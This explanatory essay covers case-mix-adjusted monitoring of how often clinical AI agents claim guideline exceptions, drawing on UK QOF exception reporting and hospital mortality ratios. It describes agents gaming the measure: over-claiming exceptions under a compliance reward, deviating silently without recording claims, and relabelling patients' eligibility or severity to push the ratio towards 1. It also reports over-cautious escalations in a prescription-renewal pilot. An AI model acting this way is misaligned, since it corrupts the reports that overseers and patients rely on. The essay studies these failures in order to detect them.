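# Monitoring how often clinical AI agents claim exceptions, against case-mix-adjusted expectations

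## What an exception claim is and how its rate is counted

Clinical guidelines set out how to treat the typical patient with a condition, but the recommended treatment would harm a few atypical patients. A clinical AI agent, meaning an AI system that makes or recommends clinical decisions, therefore needs a way to record that a guideline does not fit a particular patient, and why. Such a statement is an *exception claim*. The agent's *exception rate* is the number of exception claims it makes divided by the number of decisions in which the guideline applied.

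Monitoring compares an agent's exception rate with the rate expected for its own patients, and tests whether the difference is more than chance would explain. Nobody appears to have published a deployment or trial of the whole method on AI agents. Its parts come from pay-for-performance schemes in general practice, the statistical monitoring of surgeons and the economics of quotas, so much of the evidence is about people.

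Atrial fibrillation shows why guidelines need exceptions. This irregular heart rhythm lets clots form in the heart, which raises the risk of a stroke. Doctors estimate that risk with the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which adds points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and other factors. Patients with a high enough score usually get an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. NHS England's *2019/20 General Medical Services (GMS) contract Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (2019) based a payment to family doctors on the share of patients scoring 2 or more who take the drug. A 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure scores 4, so the rule applies to her. But if she had a bleed in her brain three weeks ago, an anticoagulant might kill her.

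An agent that withholds the drug and records the bleed as its reason has claimed a *warranted exception*, one that independent clinicians reviewing the case would accept. If it withholds the drug and records nothing, that is a *silent deviation*. If it prescribes the drug because the rule calls for it, and claims no exception, it is *under-claiming*. An agent is *over-claiming* when it claims exceptions that reviewers would reject, such as one for an otherwise healthy 76-year-old man because he once had a nosebleed.

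A reward for compliance can lead an agent to claim unwarranted exceptions or to miss warranted ones. Suppose an agent gets 1 point when the patient's care meets the guideline, loses 1 when it does not, and gets 0 when it claims an exception. If the guideline is a blood pressure target and the agent has a 40% chance of getting this patient there, trying scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. Claiming an exception scores 0, so the agent does better by claiming one, although nothing about the patient makes the target wrong. Under the anticoagulant rule, the same scheme discourages warranted exceptions. Writing the prescription always meets the guideline and gets the point, so the agent never scores better by claiming an exception, and it prescribes the anticoagulant to the woman with the brain bleed.

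Real training rewards are less crude than that. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) train a language model with credit for a correct final answer and extra credit for reasoning that resembles a guideline's chain of steps. They give the extra credit only when the answer is correct, because reasoning can follow a guideline faithfully and still reach the wrong answer for the patient. On MedGUIDE, a set of cancer cases built from guideline decision trees, one of their models scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence. The condition guards against blind compliance as long as every case comes with a correct answer, but nobody supplies those answers in live practice. The reward also has no term for a claim that the guideline does not fit.

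Checking exception claims one at a time can miss that an agent is claiming more of them than expected. Suppose an agent makes 400 anticoagulant decisions and claims 60 exceptions, most of them citing frailty and a risk of falls. A reviewer who opens any one of these charts finds an old patient who has fallen, and a judgement that a careful doctor might well have made. But if a similar set of patients ordinarily yields about 20 claims (estimating that number is a separate subject), about 40 claims need explaining. This excess is visible in the rate but not in any single chart, though the rate can't be used to identify which 40 claims are responsible.

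### Exception reporting in general practice

The closest human precedent is the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which the UK introduced in 2004 to pay general practices for the quality of their care. *Mind the gap!* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimated cost of £1.8 billion a year. In the first year, the payments made up about a quarter of a typical family doctor's pay. Practices could earn up to 1,050 points on a list of indicators, including 550 for clinical care. From 2005-06, each point was worth £124.60 to a typical practice.

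One indicator measured the percentage of patients with coronary heart disease and a weakened left ventricle who were taking an ACE inhibitor, a drug that eases the load on the heart. Payment began at 25% and rose to the full 10 points at 70%. Suppose a practice treats 63 of its 100 such patients, which earns about 8.4 points if the scale is linear. If it then reports 10 of the untreated patients as exceptions, they leave the denominator and its rate becomes 63 out of 90, or 70%. The practice now collects all 10 points, roughly £194 more, without treating anyone else. With *N* eligible patients, *X* treated and *E* excepted, the scheme paid on *X*/(*N* − *E*), while the share of patients treated was *X*/*N*.

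Across 8,407 English practices, Fleetcroft and colleagues found an average gap of 13.3 percentage points between the share of the maximum payment that practices earned and the share of patients who got the care. Exceptions accounted for 48% of the gap, and the rest came from paying practices in full at thresholds below 100%. The researchers still wanted to keep exceptions, because doctors should not be pressured to prescribe inappropriately to hit an indicator.

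The government and the British Medical Association had agreed nine permitted reasons:

- the patient had ignored or refused at least three invitations to a review;
- a review was inappropriate, for example in terminal illness or extreme frailty;
- the patient was newly diagnosed or newly registered;
- the patient was already on the highest dose they could tolerate;
- the drug was clinically inappropriate, for example because of an allergy;
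- the patient had tried the drug and not tolerated it;
- the patient declined the test or treatment;
- another illness made the treatment inappropriate;
- the necessary service was unavailable.

Fleetcroft and colleagues give a national exception rate of 5.55% of patients for 2005-06. The official report for 2006-07, *The Quality and Outcomes Framework*, put the overall rate for England at 5.83%, and 460 practices (5.5%) had rates above 10%. The overall rate then fell to 5.26% in 2007-08 and 4.87% in 2008-09, according to the later exception statistics in *Quality and Outcomes Framework*. In 2008-09, the rate was 6.88% for indicators measuring an outcome, such as a blood pressure below target, and 1.70% for indicators measuring a process, such as taking a blood pressure reading.

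The toy reward above would predict that difference, since a doctor can always take a reading but cannot always bring it down. An innocent explanation fits just as well, because being on the highest tolerable dose is a reason for missing a target but not for skipping a measurement. The rates do not show which explanation is right. The umbrella review *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* found that doctors could game the process, but that does not establish how much they did so. According to *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, a practice's data had to be verified under the scheme if its level of exceptions was unusually high or unusually low.

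Scotland left the scheme in April 2016, as *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* records. England kept it, but replaced exception reporting with the "personalised care adjustment" on 1 April 2019. *National GP Contract Agreement 2019*, a briefing on the change, called the old process a "blunt instrument" and objected that critics, including the care regulator, had read high rates as a sign of poor care. The rate is still calculated the same way, with patients who have an adjustment and have not had the treatment removed from the denominator. The main difference is in how practices record the reasons.

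NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists six criteria, which differ in how much judgement they need. Patients are excluded automatically if they registered or were diagnosed in the last three months of the year and lack the required measurements, or in the last nine months and have not reached the clinical standard. Exclusion for failure to respond is almost automatic, because software identifies it from coded invitations (at least two, a week or more apart, and three for cervical screening). The remaining criteria require somebody to decide to enter a code recording that the service is unavailable, the treatment is clinically unsuitable, or the patient has declined it. NHS England expects clinical unsuitability to be the main reason, and it forbids blanket adjustments for groups of patients.

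An AI agent's exception claim resembles these discretionary adjustments. If a monitor also counted automatic removals, the rate would reflect patient turnover as well as the agent's judgement.

### Counting step by step

The methods notes to the English statistics, *Quality and Outcomes Framework*, define the rate as the number of adjustments divided by the sum of adjustments and patients left in the denominator. With 10 patients adjusted and 90 left, the rate is 10/100, or 10%. The same convention suits an agent. A decision in which the agent claims an exception still counts as one in which the guideline applied, so it stays in the denominator.

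Deciding which decisions belong in the denominator is harder. The English scheme separates adjustments from "exclusions", which are patients an indicator never covered, such as men for cervical screening. Software identifies the exclusions by applying fixed rules to the patient record. An agent's monitor needs the same separation, and the agent should play no part in making it. Suppose the record shows 200 patients with atrial fibrillation and a score of 2 or more. The agent classifies 20 of them as outside the guideline and claims exceptions for 10 others. If the monitor accepts the classification, the exception rate is 10/180, or 5.6%. If it uses the record instead, the agent has set the guideline aside for 30 of 200 patients, or 15%. An agent under pressure to lower its exception rate could learn to classify patients as out of scope, so the eligibility rule has to use recorded facts such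 as diagnosis, age and score.

In the English scheme, achievement overrides an adjustment, so a patient whom the doctor has coded as unsuitable but who then gets the treatment anyway counts as treated, and the adjustment is dropped. This is sensible for payment, but in a monitor it would remove some of the evidence of over-claiming. A claim should therefore stay in the count once the agent has made it, whatever happens to the patient afterwards. Missing data can also distort the rate. A few English practices submit no adjustment data, yet their patients remain in the national denominator and lower the rate. The effect there is minimal (under 1% of the data), but if a hospital's software dropped the claim field, an agent could appear to claim far fewer exceptions than it does. The monitor should exclude the agent's decisions at that hospital until somebody repairs the log.

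The natural unit for counting an agent's exception claims is one patient and one guideline, because one visit can trigger several guidelines. A patient with atrial fibrillation and diabetes, for example, may need both an anticoagulant decision and a blood sugar decision, so the agent could claim up to two exceptions in that visit. The English statistics count adjustments by indicator and come with a warning that adding them up across a condition counts some patients more than once.

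Repeat visits distort the count more than anything else discussed so far. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 95 come once and need no exception, while 5 have a permanent contraindication and come six times each. If every visit counts, the agent makes 30 claims in 125 decisions, a rate of 24%. If each patient counts once, the rate is 5%, though the agent's judgement is the same. NHS England's rules handle this by counting a patient once per indicator and by letting doctors enter a permanent reason, such as an allergy, only once, while other reasons need a new entry each year. An agent's monitor can similarly treat all of a patient's visits under one guideline within a fixed period, perhaps a year, as one decision. This would hide cases where an agent claims an exception in March and drops it in April with nothing new in the chart, so the visit-by-visit log is worth keeping too.

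The count then needs to be split by guideline, because rates differ widely between guidelines. *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026), which covers 6,145 practices, reports an adjustment rate of 28.5% for the indicators on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease) and 1.8% for those on smoking. If an agent claimed exceptions in 28% of COPD decisions and 2% of smoking decisions, its combined rate would rise from 4.6% to 7.2% when the COPD share of its decisions rose from a tenth to a fifth, even though its behaviour had not changed.

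Splitting the count by reason takes more planning. Several reasons may apply to one patient, and the English rules record them all but count only the first in a fixed order, so that the counts by reason don't add up to more than the total. For example, a patient who registered two months ago and has also declined the treatment counts as having declined. The published national figures still cannot be broken down by the six criteria for adjustments, because the system that collects them exists to calculate payments and uses codes that do not match the criteria. Anyone building a log for AI agents can avoid this problem by giving the reason its own field from the start, with a short fixed list of options and space for free text.

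Finally, each claim needs a label for the version of the agent that made it. A new model or configuration may judge patients differently, so it counts as a new agent. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes Polaris, a system of AI agents that talks with patients by phone and escalates some calls to human staff. Version 3 escalated 3.40% of connected calls in June 2025, and version 4 escalated 0.77% in August. Pooling equal numbers of calls from each would give a rate of about 2.1%, which is not close to either version's rate.

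### Silent deviations and missing claims

The exception rate counts only recorded claims, but an agent can make errors without recording any. Suppose four agents each make 200 anticoagulant decisions on identical patients, and independent clinicians reviewing every chart would find 20 warranted exceptions.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception claims | 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
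| Claims that are warranted | 20 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Silent deviations | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Guideline followed where an exception was warranted | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Exception rate | 10% | 4% | 4% | 10% |

B and C have the same exception rate, but B departed from the guideline in 30 of 200 cases, 50% more often than A, and recorded few of those departures as exceptions. A program can find such silent deviations by comparing what the agent ordered with what the guideline recommends and listing every mismatch that has no claim attached. For B, it would list 22. This works well for a rule such as "anticoagulant, yes or no" but badly for one such as "consider referral". Where this check is possible, the number of silent deviations should be reported beside the exception rate, because otherwise the easiest way to lower the rate is to stop recording claims.

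Agent C is more troubling. Twelve of its patients received a drug they should not have had, but the guideline called for the drug, so there is no mismatch between the guideline and the agent's orders. C's log is identical to that of a faultless agent whose 200 patients included only 8 with a warranted exception. To tell the two apart, clinicians have to review decisions in which the agent complied, which nothing prompts them to do. A random sample of 32 of C's 192 compliant decisions would contain two of the twelve errors on average, and about one such sample in ten would contain none.

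Agent D claims exceptions at the same rate as Agent A, but half of its claims are unwarranted, and it misses the same number of warranted exceptions. These errors cancel out in the total, so a rate at the right level is weaker evidence than it seems that an agent is claiming exceptions correctly.

### What operators of AI agents count today

No published deployment from 2025 or 2026 seems to log exception claims in this sense. Operators mostly log escalations, in which the agent passes a case to a person. An agent may escalate because a guideline does not fit, but also because data are missing, the patient asks for a human, or a rule requires it. Escalation rates are therefore at best a rough proxy for the exception rate.

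The best documented case is in Utah, where the company Doctronic has since January 2026 run an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and automatically escalates some cases, and that physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. Renewals for the next 1,000 patients are reviewed by physicians retrospectively. Healthesystems adds that the company must report every month how many requests the system received, accepted and denied, and what the supervising physician decided. These reports provide most of the data needed to calculate an exception rate, but not the reasons.

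TechTarget reported early results in which the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, then, the system escalated about nine that physicians thought it could have handled, and recommended renewal in six or seven where they disagreed. These roughly correspond to over-claiming and under-claiming, and it is rare to have figures for both. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the results come from a small sample and from the company's own physicians; the state has begun an independent review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company graded the disagreements by medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

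*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports a later count from the same pilot, based on data that Utah journalists obtained. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or under 26%. This need not contradict the 72%, because "completed by the AI" is not the same as "recommended for renewal". In the pilot's first phase a clinician had to authorise every request, and some patients may have abandoned theirs. Without a published definition of each numerator and denominator, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the agent's caution.

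Polaris counts an escalation whenever a call needs immediate transfer to a human or a review within 24 hours. Its escalation rate fell from 3.40% to 0.77%, which could mean that the newer version is better at judging which calls need escalation, or that it misses more of them. The developer reports that the error rate of the component handling escalations fell from 0.32% to 0.07% and that no error caused harm, which supports the first explanation. But these are the developer's own figures, and the number of missed escalations found depends on how thoroughly anyone checked the calls that stayed with the AI.

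Some research evaluations do count errors in both directions. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that sorts the vital signs of patients at home by urgency. It found 105 cases of overtriage (rating a case as more urgent than it was), 2.8 times the number of undertriage cases. Other studies count how clinicians respond to the AI's advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the AI gave a red alert when it detected a serious problem, and the researchers counted visits that ended with the alert unresolved. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. This is a deviation rate for clinicians, and it does not separate mistakes from warranted exceptions.

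Two proposals come nearer to a general method. *READY or Not* (2026) defines a human-review rate for agents that finish a task and then either accept their own result or escalate it, and replays saved runs to see how different escalation rules would have performed. It notes that two agents that succeed about equally often on their own can need very different amounts of human review, because one may be better at escalating the cases it gets wrong. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent for chronic disease that learns from records of clinicians overriding its recommendations and sends risky or uncertain decisions to a person. Overrides with reasons attached would help in judging which exceptions are warranted, but Singh and colleagues have so far tested the design only on simulated patients.

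## Calculating the exception rate to expect from an agent's patients

An exception rate of 6% may be too high for one agent and too low for another, because some patients need exceptions far more often than others. An agent in a nursing home should claim more exceptions than one in a student health centre. To tell whether an agent's rate is unusual, reviewers need to know how many exceptions a reasonable standard of judgement would have justified for the patients it saw.

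Statisticians who compare hospital death rates have the same problem, and they often solve it with *indirect standardisation*. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) describes a simple method, in which statisticians fit a model to all the hospitals' pooled records, use it to estimate each patient's probability of dying, and add up the probabilities for one hospital's patients. The sum is the number of deaths expected at that hospital if its patients died at the standard rates. Dividing observed deaths by expected deaths gives the standardised mortality ratio, which hospitals usually multiply by 100.

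For a clinical agent, the event is a warranted exception instead of a death. If *p* is the probability that a given patient warrants an exception, the expected count *E* is the sum of *p* over all the agent's patients. (In the payment formula earlier, *E* stood for excepted patients.) The O/E ratio is the number of exceptions the agent claimed, *O*, divided by *E*.

The model is usually a logistic regression, which has the form

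log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where the *x*'s are patient characteristics and the *b*'s are weights estimated from data. In effect, each characteristic multiplies the odds of an exception by a fixed factor. A patient with a 2% probability has odds of 1 to 49. If kidney failure multiplies the odds by 4, they become 4 to 49, a probability of 7.5%. If frailty then multiplies them by 3, they become 12 to 49, or about 20%. With only a few kinds of patient, a table of rates would do just as well. But one of the hospital models that Nicholl and colleagues used has over 5,000 combinations of characteristics, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients at all.

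In this example, the reference expects exceptions in 2% of simple patients and 15% of complex ones. Agent A (the agents here are not those in the earlier table) sees 900 simple patients and 100 complex ones, so its expected count is 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.15 = 33 exceptions. Agent B sees 400 simple patients and 600 complex ones, so its expected count is 400 × 0.02 + 600 × 0.15 = 98.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
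|---|---|---|
| Simple patients | 900 | 400 |
| Complex patients | 100 | 600 |
| Exception claims (*O*) | 60 | 95 |
| Raw exception rate | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Expected claims (*E*) | 33 | 98 |
| O/E ratio | 1.82 | 0.97 |
| Variance | 30.4 | 84.3 |
| z-score | 4.9 | −0.3 |

Even an agent that judged exactly as the reference does would rarely make exactly *E* claims. Each patient either has a claim or doesn't, and a yes-or-no event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0196 for a simple patient and 0.1275 for a complex one. If the claims are independent, the variances add up, so the variance of the total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). For agent A, that is 900 × 0.0196 + 100 × 0.1275 = 30.4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 5.5 claims. The z-score is (*O* − *E*) divided by the standard deviation. Agent A's 27 extra claims put it 4.9 standard deviations above expectation,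 and chance alone would produce such an excess well under once in 10,000 times. Agent B is 3 claims short, which is nothing. So the agent with the lower raw rate is the unusual one. (Real agents and sites vary more than this formula allows, so a working monitor would need wider limits.)

A monitor should calculate O/E for each patient group as well as the total, because the total doesn't show which group has the excess claims. Agent A's 60 claims give an O/E of 1.82 however they are divided between simple and complex patients. If 45 were for simple patients and 15 for complex ones, the agent claims exceptions at the expected rate for complex patients and at 2.5 times the expected rate for simple ones. If 18 were for simple patients and 42 for complex ones, the whole excess is among complex patients.

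Each ratio also compares an agent with the reference, so the two agents' ratios are not strictly comparable with each other. Suppose both agents claimed exceptions for 4% of simple patients and 15% of complex ones. Their judgement would be identical, but A would have 51 claims against 33 expected (a ratio of 1.55) and B would have 106 against 98 (1.08), because A sees more of the patients for whom both agents over-claim. Nicholl and colleagues give a similar example of two hospitals with mortality ratios of 105 and 112, although each kind of patient dies at the same rate in both. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, a study of neonatal units, describes the effect as a form of Simpson's paradox. The bias was mostly small between units that admitted similar babies, but five pairs that looked closely matched still had ratios more than 20% apart.

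Nicholl and colleagues propose correcting this distortion by sorting all patients into about ten bands by predicted risk, calculating each hospital's death rate within each band, and averaging those rates using the same weights for every hospital. If the weights come from the 2,000 patients of both imaginary agents together, each agent gets the correct rate of 7.85%. In data on 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, this method gave nearly the same results as the ordinary ratio, so the distortion may often be slight in practice. The method would be worth using for agents whose case mixes differ as much as A's and B's.

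### Where the reference probabilities come from

The 2% and 15% used so far were assumed, but in practice someone has to estimate them from clinicians' past decisions, other agents' behavior, or the judgment of an expert panel. Any errors in the chosen source also affect the O/E ratio.

Records of past clinicians are the cheapest source and by far the largest, but a model fitted to them predicts how often a clinician *recorded* an exception, not how often one was warranted. Kmetik, O'Toole and colleagues (2011), in *Exceptions to Outpatient Quality Measures for Coronary Artery Disease*, studied 47,075 heart patients in five American practices. Among patients for whom the guidelines recommended a drug, 3.5% had an exception and no prescription. When reviewers read a random sample of the records, they confirmed 92.6% of the exceptions that the software had reported. But in 74.6% of the cases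 that the software had counted as failures to follow the guideline, they found either an exception or a prescription that it had missed. The published summary does not separate the two, so the number of missing exceptions is unknown, but a reference built on the automatic reports would be too low. Doctors also prescribed the drug to many patients who had an exception on file, so a contraindication in the chart doesn't settle what a good clinician would do.

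Exceptions that clinicians failed to record can make a good agent appear to over-claim. If clinicians had recorded only half of the exceptions warranted among patients like agent A's, the reference would predict 16.5 claims instead of 33, and a faultless agent would have an O/E of 2. Past over-claiming by clinicians can hide over-claiming by an agent. If clinicians had claimed 50% more exceptions than were warranted, the reference would predict 49.5 claims, and an agent that over-claimed to the same degree would have an O/E of 1.

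Old records seem to contain little misuse of exceptions where no money depended on the results. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a study by Stephen Persell and colleagues, in which American doctors recorded 650 exceptions over seven months, 36 of them without a medical reason. A panel of peers judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. The inappropriate share was 10.8% for diabetes and 0.6% for preventive care. Neither Persell's doctors nor Kmetik's had a financial incentive, but British family doctors under the Quality and Outcomes Framework did. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that practices which left the scheme tended to have lower exception rates. Its data could not show whether the exceptions were justified, so the difference may or may not reflect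 misuse. Still, an operator with a choice of records should prefer those from settings where pay did not depend on the results.

Peer agents log their claims in the same format as the agent under test, and they see this year's patients. But comparing an agent with its peers shows only how it differs from them. When a statistician fits a logistic model to the pooled records of all the agents, the total expected claims equal the total observed claims. The agents therefore have a combined O/E of 1 even if every one of them claims twice as many exceptions as it should, which could easily happen if they share a model or a reward.

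An agent that makes a large share of the decisions also pulls the reference rate towards its own. Suppose one agent makes 80% of the decisions and claims exceptions at twice the right rate, while the others see similar patients and claim at exactly the right rate. The pooled rate is then 1.8 times the right one, so the over-claiming agent has an O/E of 1.11 and the others have 0.56. Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, note that the Netherlands leaves "atypical" hospitals out of its reference. They expect this would change little in England, where general hospitals account for about 94% of the admissions in the data. Leaving one agent out of a pool of five or six could change the reference a great deal, and an operator should at least exclude the agent under test from its own reference.

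A panel of independent clinicians comes closest to measuring how often an exception is warranted. The clinicians review a sample of cases without seeing what the agent did and decide whether the guideline should apply to each patient. A statistician then fits the model to their answers. The sample has to include patients for whom nobody claimed an exception. Persell's reviewers looked only at recorded exceptions, which is enough to find unjustified claims but not to estimate how many claims to expect.

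Expert reviewers make errors too, and because exceptions are rare, even small error rates can distort the estimate. Among simple patients, of whom 2% warrant an exception, a reviewer who misses a tenth of those and wrongly accepts an exception for 2% of the rest will find exceptions in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.8% of cases, nearly double the correct rate. A majority vote of three such reviewers lowers this to about 2.1% if their mistakes are independent, but it helps much less if all three trained in the same department and share its habits.

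Good clinicians sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Bottle and colleagues describe case-note review as the gold standard for deciding whether a death was preventable, but list disagreement between reviewers among its inherent difficulties. Reviewers probably also disagree about whether frailty or the risk of falls justifies withholding an anticoagulant. If an agent sees 100 frail patients of a kind for whom 60% of clinicians would accept an exception, a large panel that decides by majority will accept it for all 100, and an agent that claims 60 will appear to under-claim. It is better to keep the individual votes and enter 0.6 for each patient.

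Panels also take a lot of clinicians' time, so the samples are small. Persell's reviewers took less than five minutes a case. At agent A's expected rate of 3.3%, a sample with 50 warranted exceptions needs about 1,500 cases, or up to 125 hours of review. Even then, the standard error of the estimated overall rate is roughly 14% of the rate (one divided by the square root of 50). Allowing for this lowers agent A's z-score from 4.9 to about 3.7, which is still high. The problem is worse for an agent with ten times as many patients, because chance variation in the number of claims becomes small relative to the total while the 14% error doesn't change. A reference rate that was 14% too low would then give a faultless agent a z-score close to 3.

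Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, measured how estimation error affects a chart that tracks deaths after heart surgery. They designed the chart to raise one false alarm per 1,000 patients and estimated patients' expected risk of death from samples with about 50 deaths. Depending on the sample, the true interval between false alarms ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients. Most of the error came from estimating the overall death rate rather than the weights on patients' characteristics.

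If the same holds for exceptions, an operator could combine two of the sources. Clinicians' records, which are plentiful, would supply the weights, and the panel would only have to set the overall level by re-estimating *b*₀ in the formula. This works if clinicians missed or misused exceptions to about the same degree for every kind of patient. Persell's figures for diabetes and preventive care suggest that they didn't, so the operator would be wise to set the level separately for each guideline.

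### Which patient characteristics may enter the model

A reference model should use only characteristics that the agent cannot change. This excludes anything the agent writes in the record and anything that results from its decisions.

Agent A, for example, made 60 claims against 33 expected. Each patient who moves from the simple group to the complex group adds 0.13 to the expected count. If the agent writes the severity note that determines who is complex, it can bring the expected count to 60 and its O/E to 1.00 by relabelling only 208 of its 900 simple patients, without changing any treatment. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because if training rewards a ratio near 1, it will reinforce a habit of listing more diagnoses just as it would better judgement.

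The expected count can move a long way, as it did at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where inspectors found poor care that had led to unnecessary deaths. According to Bottle and colleagues, the trust's mortality ratio peaked at 138 in early 2006 and then fell steadily, even though the proportion of its patients who died rose slightly until early 2008. The ratio fell because expected deaths rose. The average comorbidity score, which measures how many other illnesses a patient has and how serious they are, rose from 2.8 in 2006-07 to 4.7 in 2008-09. Bottle and colleagues attribute some of the rise in expected deaths to changes in coding and think a real change in the patients is unlikely. The trust had responded to its high published ratio largely by investigating whether poor recording was to blame. That need not have been dishonest, because the old codes may well have left illnesses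 out.

Codes for palliative care are another example. A model that adjusts for them assigns a higher risk of death to patients who have them, so using the codes more often lowers a hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that English hospitals applied the code to 5% of deaths in 2007-08 and 11.3% by spring 2009, and some hospitals used it for more than half of their deaths in 2008-09. Brian Jarman, who developed the hospital ratio, believed that a handful of hospitals had significantly lowered their adjusted death rates this way, though some may have been right to use the code so often. When England introduced a new official mortality index, its designers left palliative care out of the adjustment because hospitals varied so much in how they recorded it. CHKS's *Mortality measurement* (2011) gives recording rates from under 2% to 39%.

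However, hospitals under scrutiny do not always recode in their own favour. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that most English trusts appeared to have changed their data after an alert about deaths from heart attacks or sepsis, but the changes raised their relative risk of death slightly, by 1% to 5%. Careless coding can also make a hospital look worse. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, one hospital's ratio rose because its expected deaths fell, apparently after its coders began recording fewer diagnoses per patient. Plotting an agent's observed and expected claims as separate lines shows which of the two has changed, which the ratio alone cannot show.

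All this evidence concerns hospitals, where coders, doctors and managers are different people. An AI agent may draft the note, choose the codes and make the treatment decision within the same minute, so the case for caution is stronger. The simplest safeguard is to use only the patient characteristics that other people had recorded before the agent's first contact. But some patients are sicker than their old records suggest, and an agent that sees many of them will seem to over-claim. One way to judge the size of this problem is to calculate *E* twice, with and without the characteristics that the agent records. If agent A's ratio is 1.8 without them and 1.0 with them, clinicians should check a sample of its severity notes against the patients.

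Mistakes about which patients belong in the count may do more damage than mistakes about their characteristics. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospital codes with a careful reading of the charts. For the median risk factor, the codes identified only 53% of the patients who had it. Yet when the researchers identified sepsis patients from the charts and used the codes only for risk factors, the hospitals' adjusted death rates still correlated at 0.91 with the correct ones. When they also used the codes to identify sepsis patients, the correlation fell to 0.09. For an agent, the rule for deciding when a guideline applies therefore deserves at least as much protection as the severity score.

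Consequences of the agent's decisions are harder to spot because other people often record them. Bottle and colleagues advise against adjusting hospital death rates for billing categories, which depend on the treatment given and include complications. Repeat operations are risky, but if a surgeon has to operate again because the first attempt went badly, adjusting for the repeat hides the surgeon's failure. Adjusting for referral to a specialist could hide an agent's excess exceptions in the same way. Suppose clinicians mostly refer patients whom the guideline fits badly, so 30% of referred patients in the reference data have an exception. An agent then refers 200 patients who did not need referral and claims exceptions for 60 of them. If the model adjusts for referral, the expected number is also 60, so the comparison shows no excess among these patients.

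Whether to adjust for deprivation is less obvious. Boeckxstaens, De Smedt and colleagues (2011), in *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, found one study in which doctors were more likely to except diabetic patients who lived in deprived areas, and another, on stroke and related diseases, in which deprivation made no difference. The umbrella review *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* adds that the patients doctors except more often tend to be older, poorer and sicker, and are more likely to die within the following year. Age and illness can be good clinical reasons for an exception. Poverty itself seldom is, though it may be a sign of unrecorded illness. If the model includes deprivation, and past doctors excepted poor patients too readily, an agent that does the same will have an O/E of 1. It would be safer for the operator to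 leave deprivation out of the model and report the exception rates of richer and poorer patients side by side.

### The constant risk fallacy

Adjusting for a characteristic that the agent cannot influence may still introduce bias if the characteristic means different things at different sites. Nicholl had pointed out that case-mix adjustment assumes a constant relation between each characteristic and the outcome, and can create bias where that relation varies. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) used this *constant risk fallacy* to criticise England's published hospital ratios in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*.

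They begin with two imaginary hospitals that have identical patients and care, each with 7,000 admissions and 1,500 deaths. Coders at the second hospital leave out many of the patients' other illnesses, so the model expects only 743 deaths there, and its ratio comes to 202 instead of 100. The raw comparison was fair, but the adjustment makes the second hospital look about twice as bad as the first. The same thing could happen to agent B. If staff at its clinic recorded only 300 of its 600 complex patients as complex, the expected count would drop from 98 to 59. The O/E would rise from 0.97 to 1.61 and the z-score from −0.3 to 5.0, so B would look as suspicious as A.

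The relation can vary even when everybody records accurately. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admit many mildly ill patients as emergencies and send them home the same day. In the four West Midlands hospitals that Mohammed and colleagues studied, the share of emergency patients sent home on the day they arrived ranged from about 10% to 20%. A model that treats all emergencies alike predicts too many deaths at a hospital with many mild cases, which makes the hospital look better than it is. The relation between a frailty flag and exceptions could vary in the same way if nurses at one clinic flag everybody over 80 and nurses at another flag only patients who fail a walking test.

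Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether each characteristic's recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age, sex and deprivation, which depends on the home address, would not change, but the comorbidity score and emergency status would. They also propose holding the model's predicted risk fixed and testing whether a characteristic adds more to the odds of death at some hospitals than at others. Emergency admission failed this test badly. Depending on the hospital and year, it raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the model had allowed for. The comorbidity score also failed in the first two years, but the differences between hospitals shrank as coders recorded more diagnoses, which suggests that coding had caused them.

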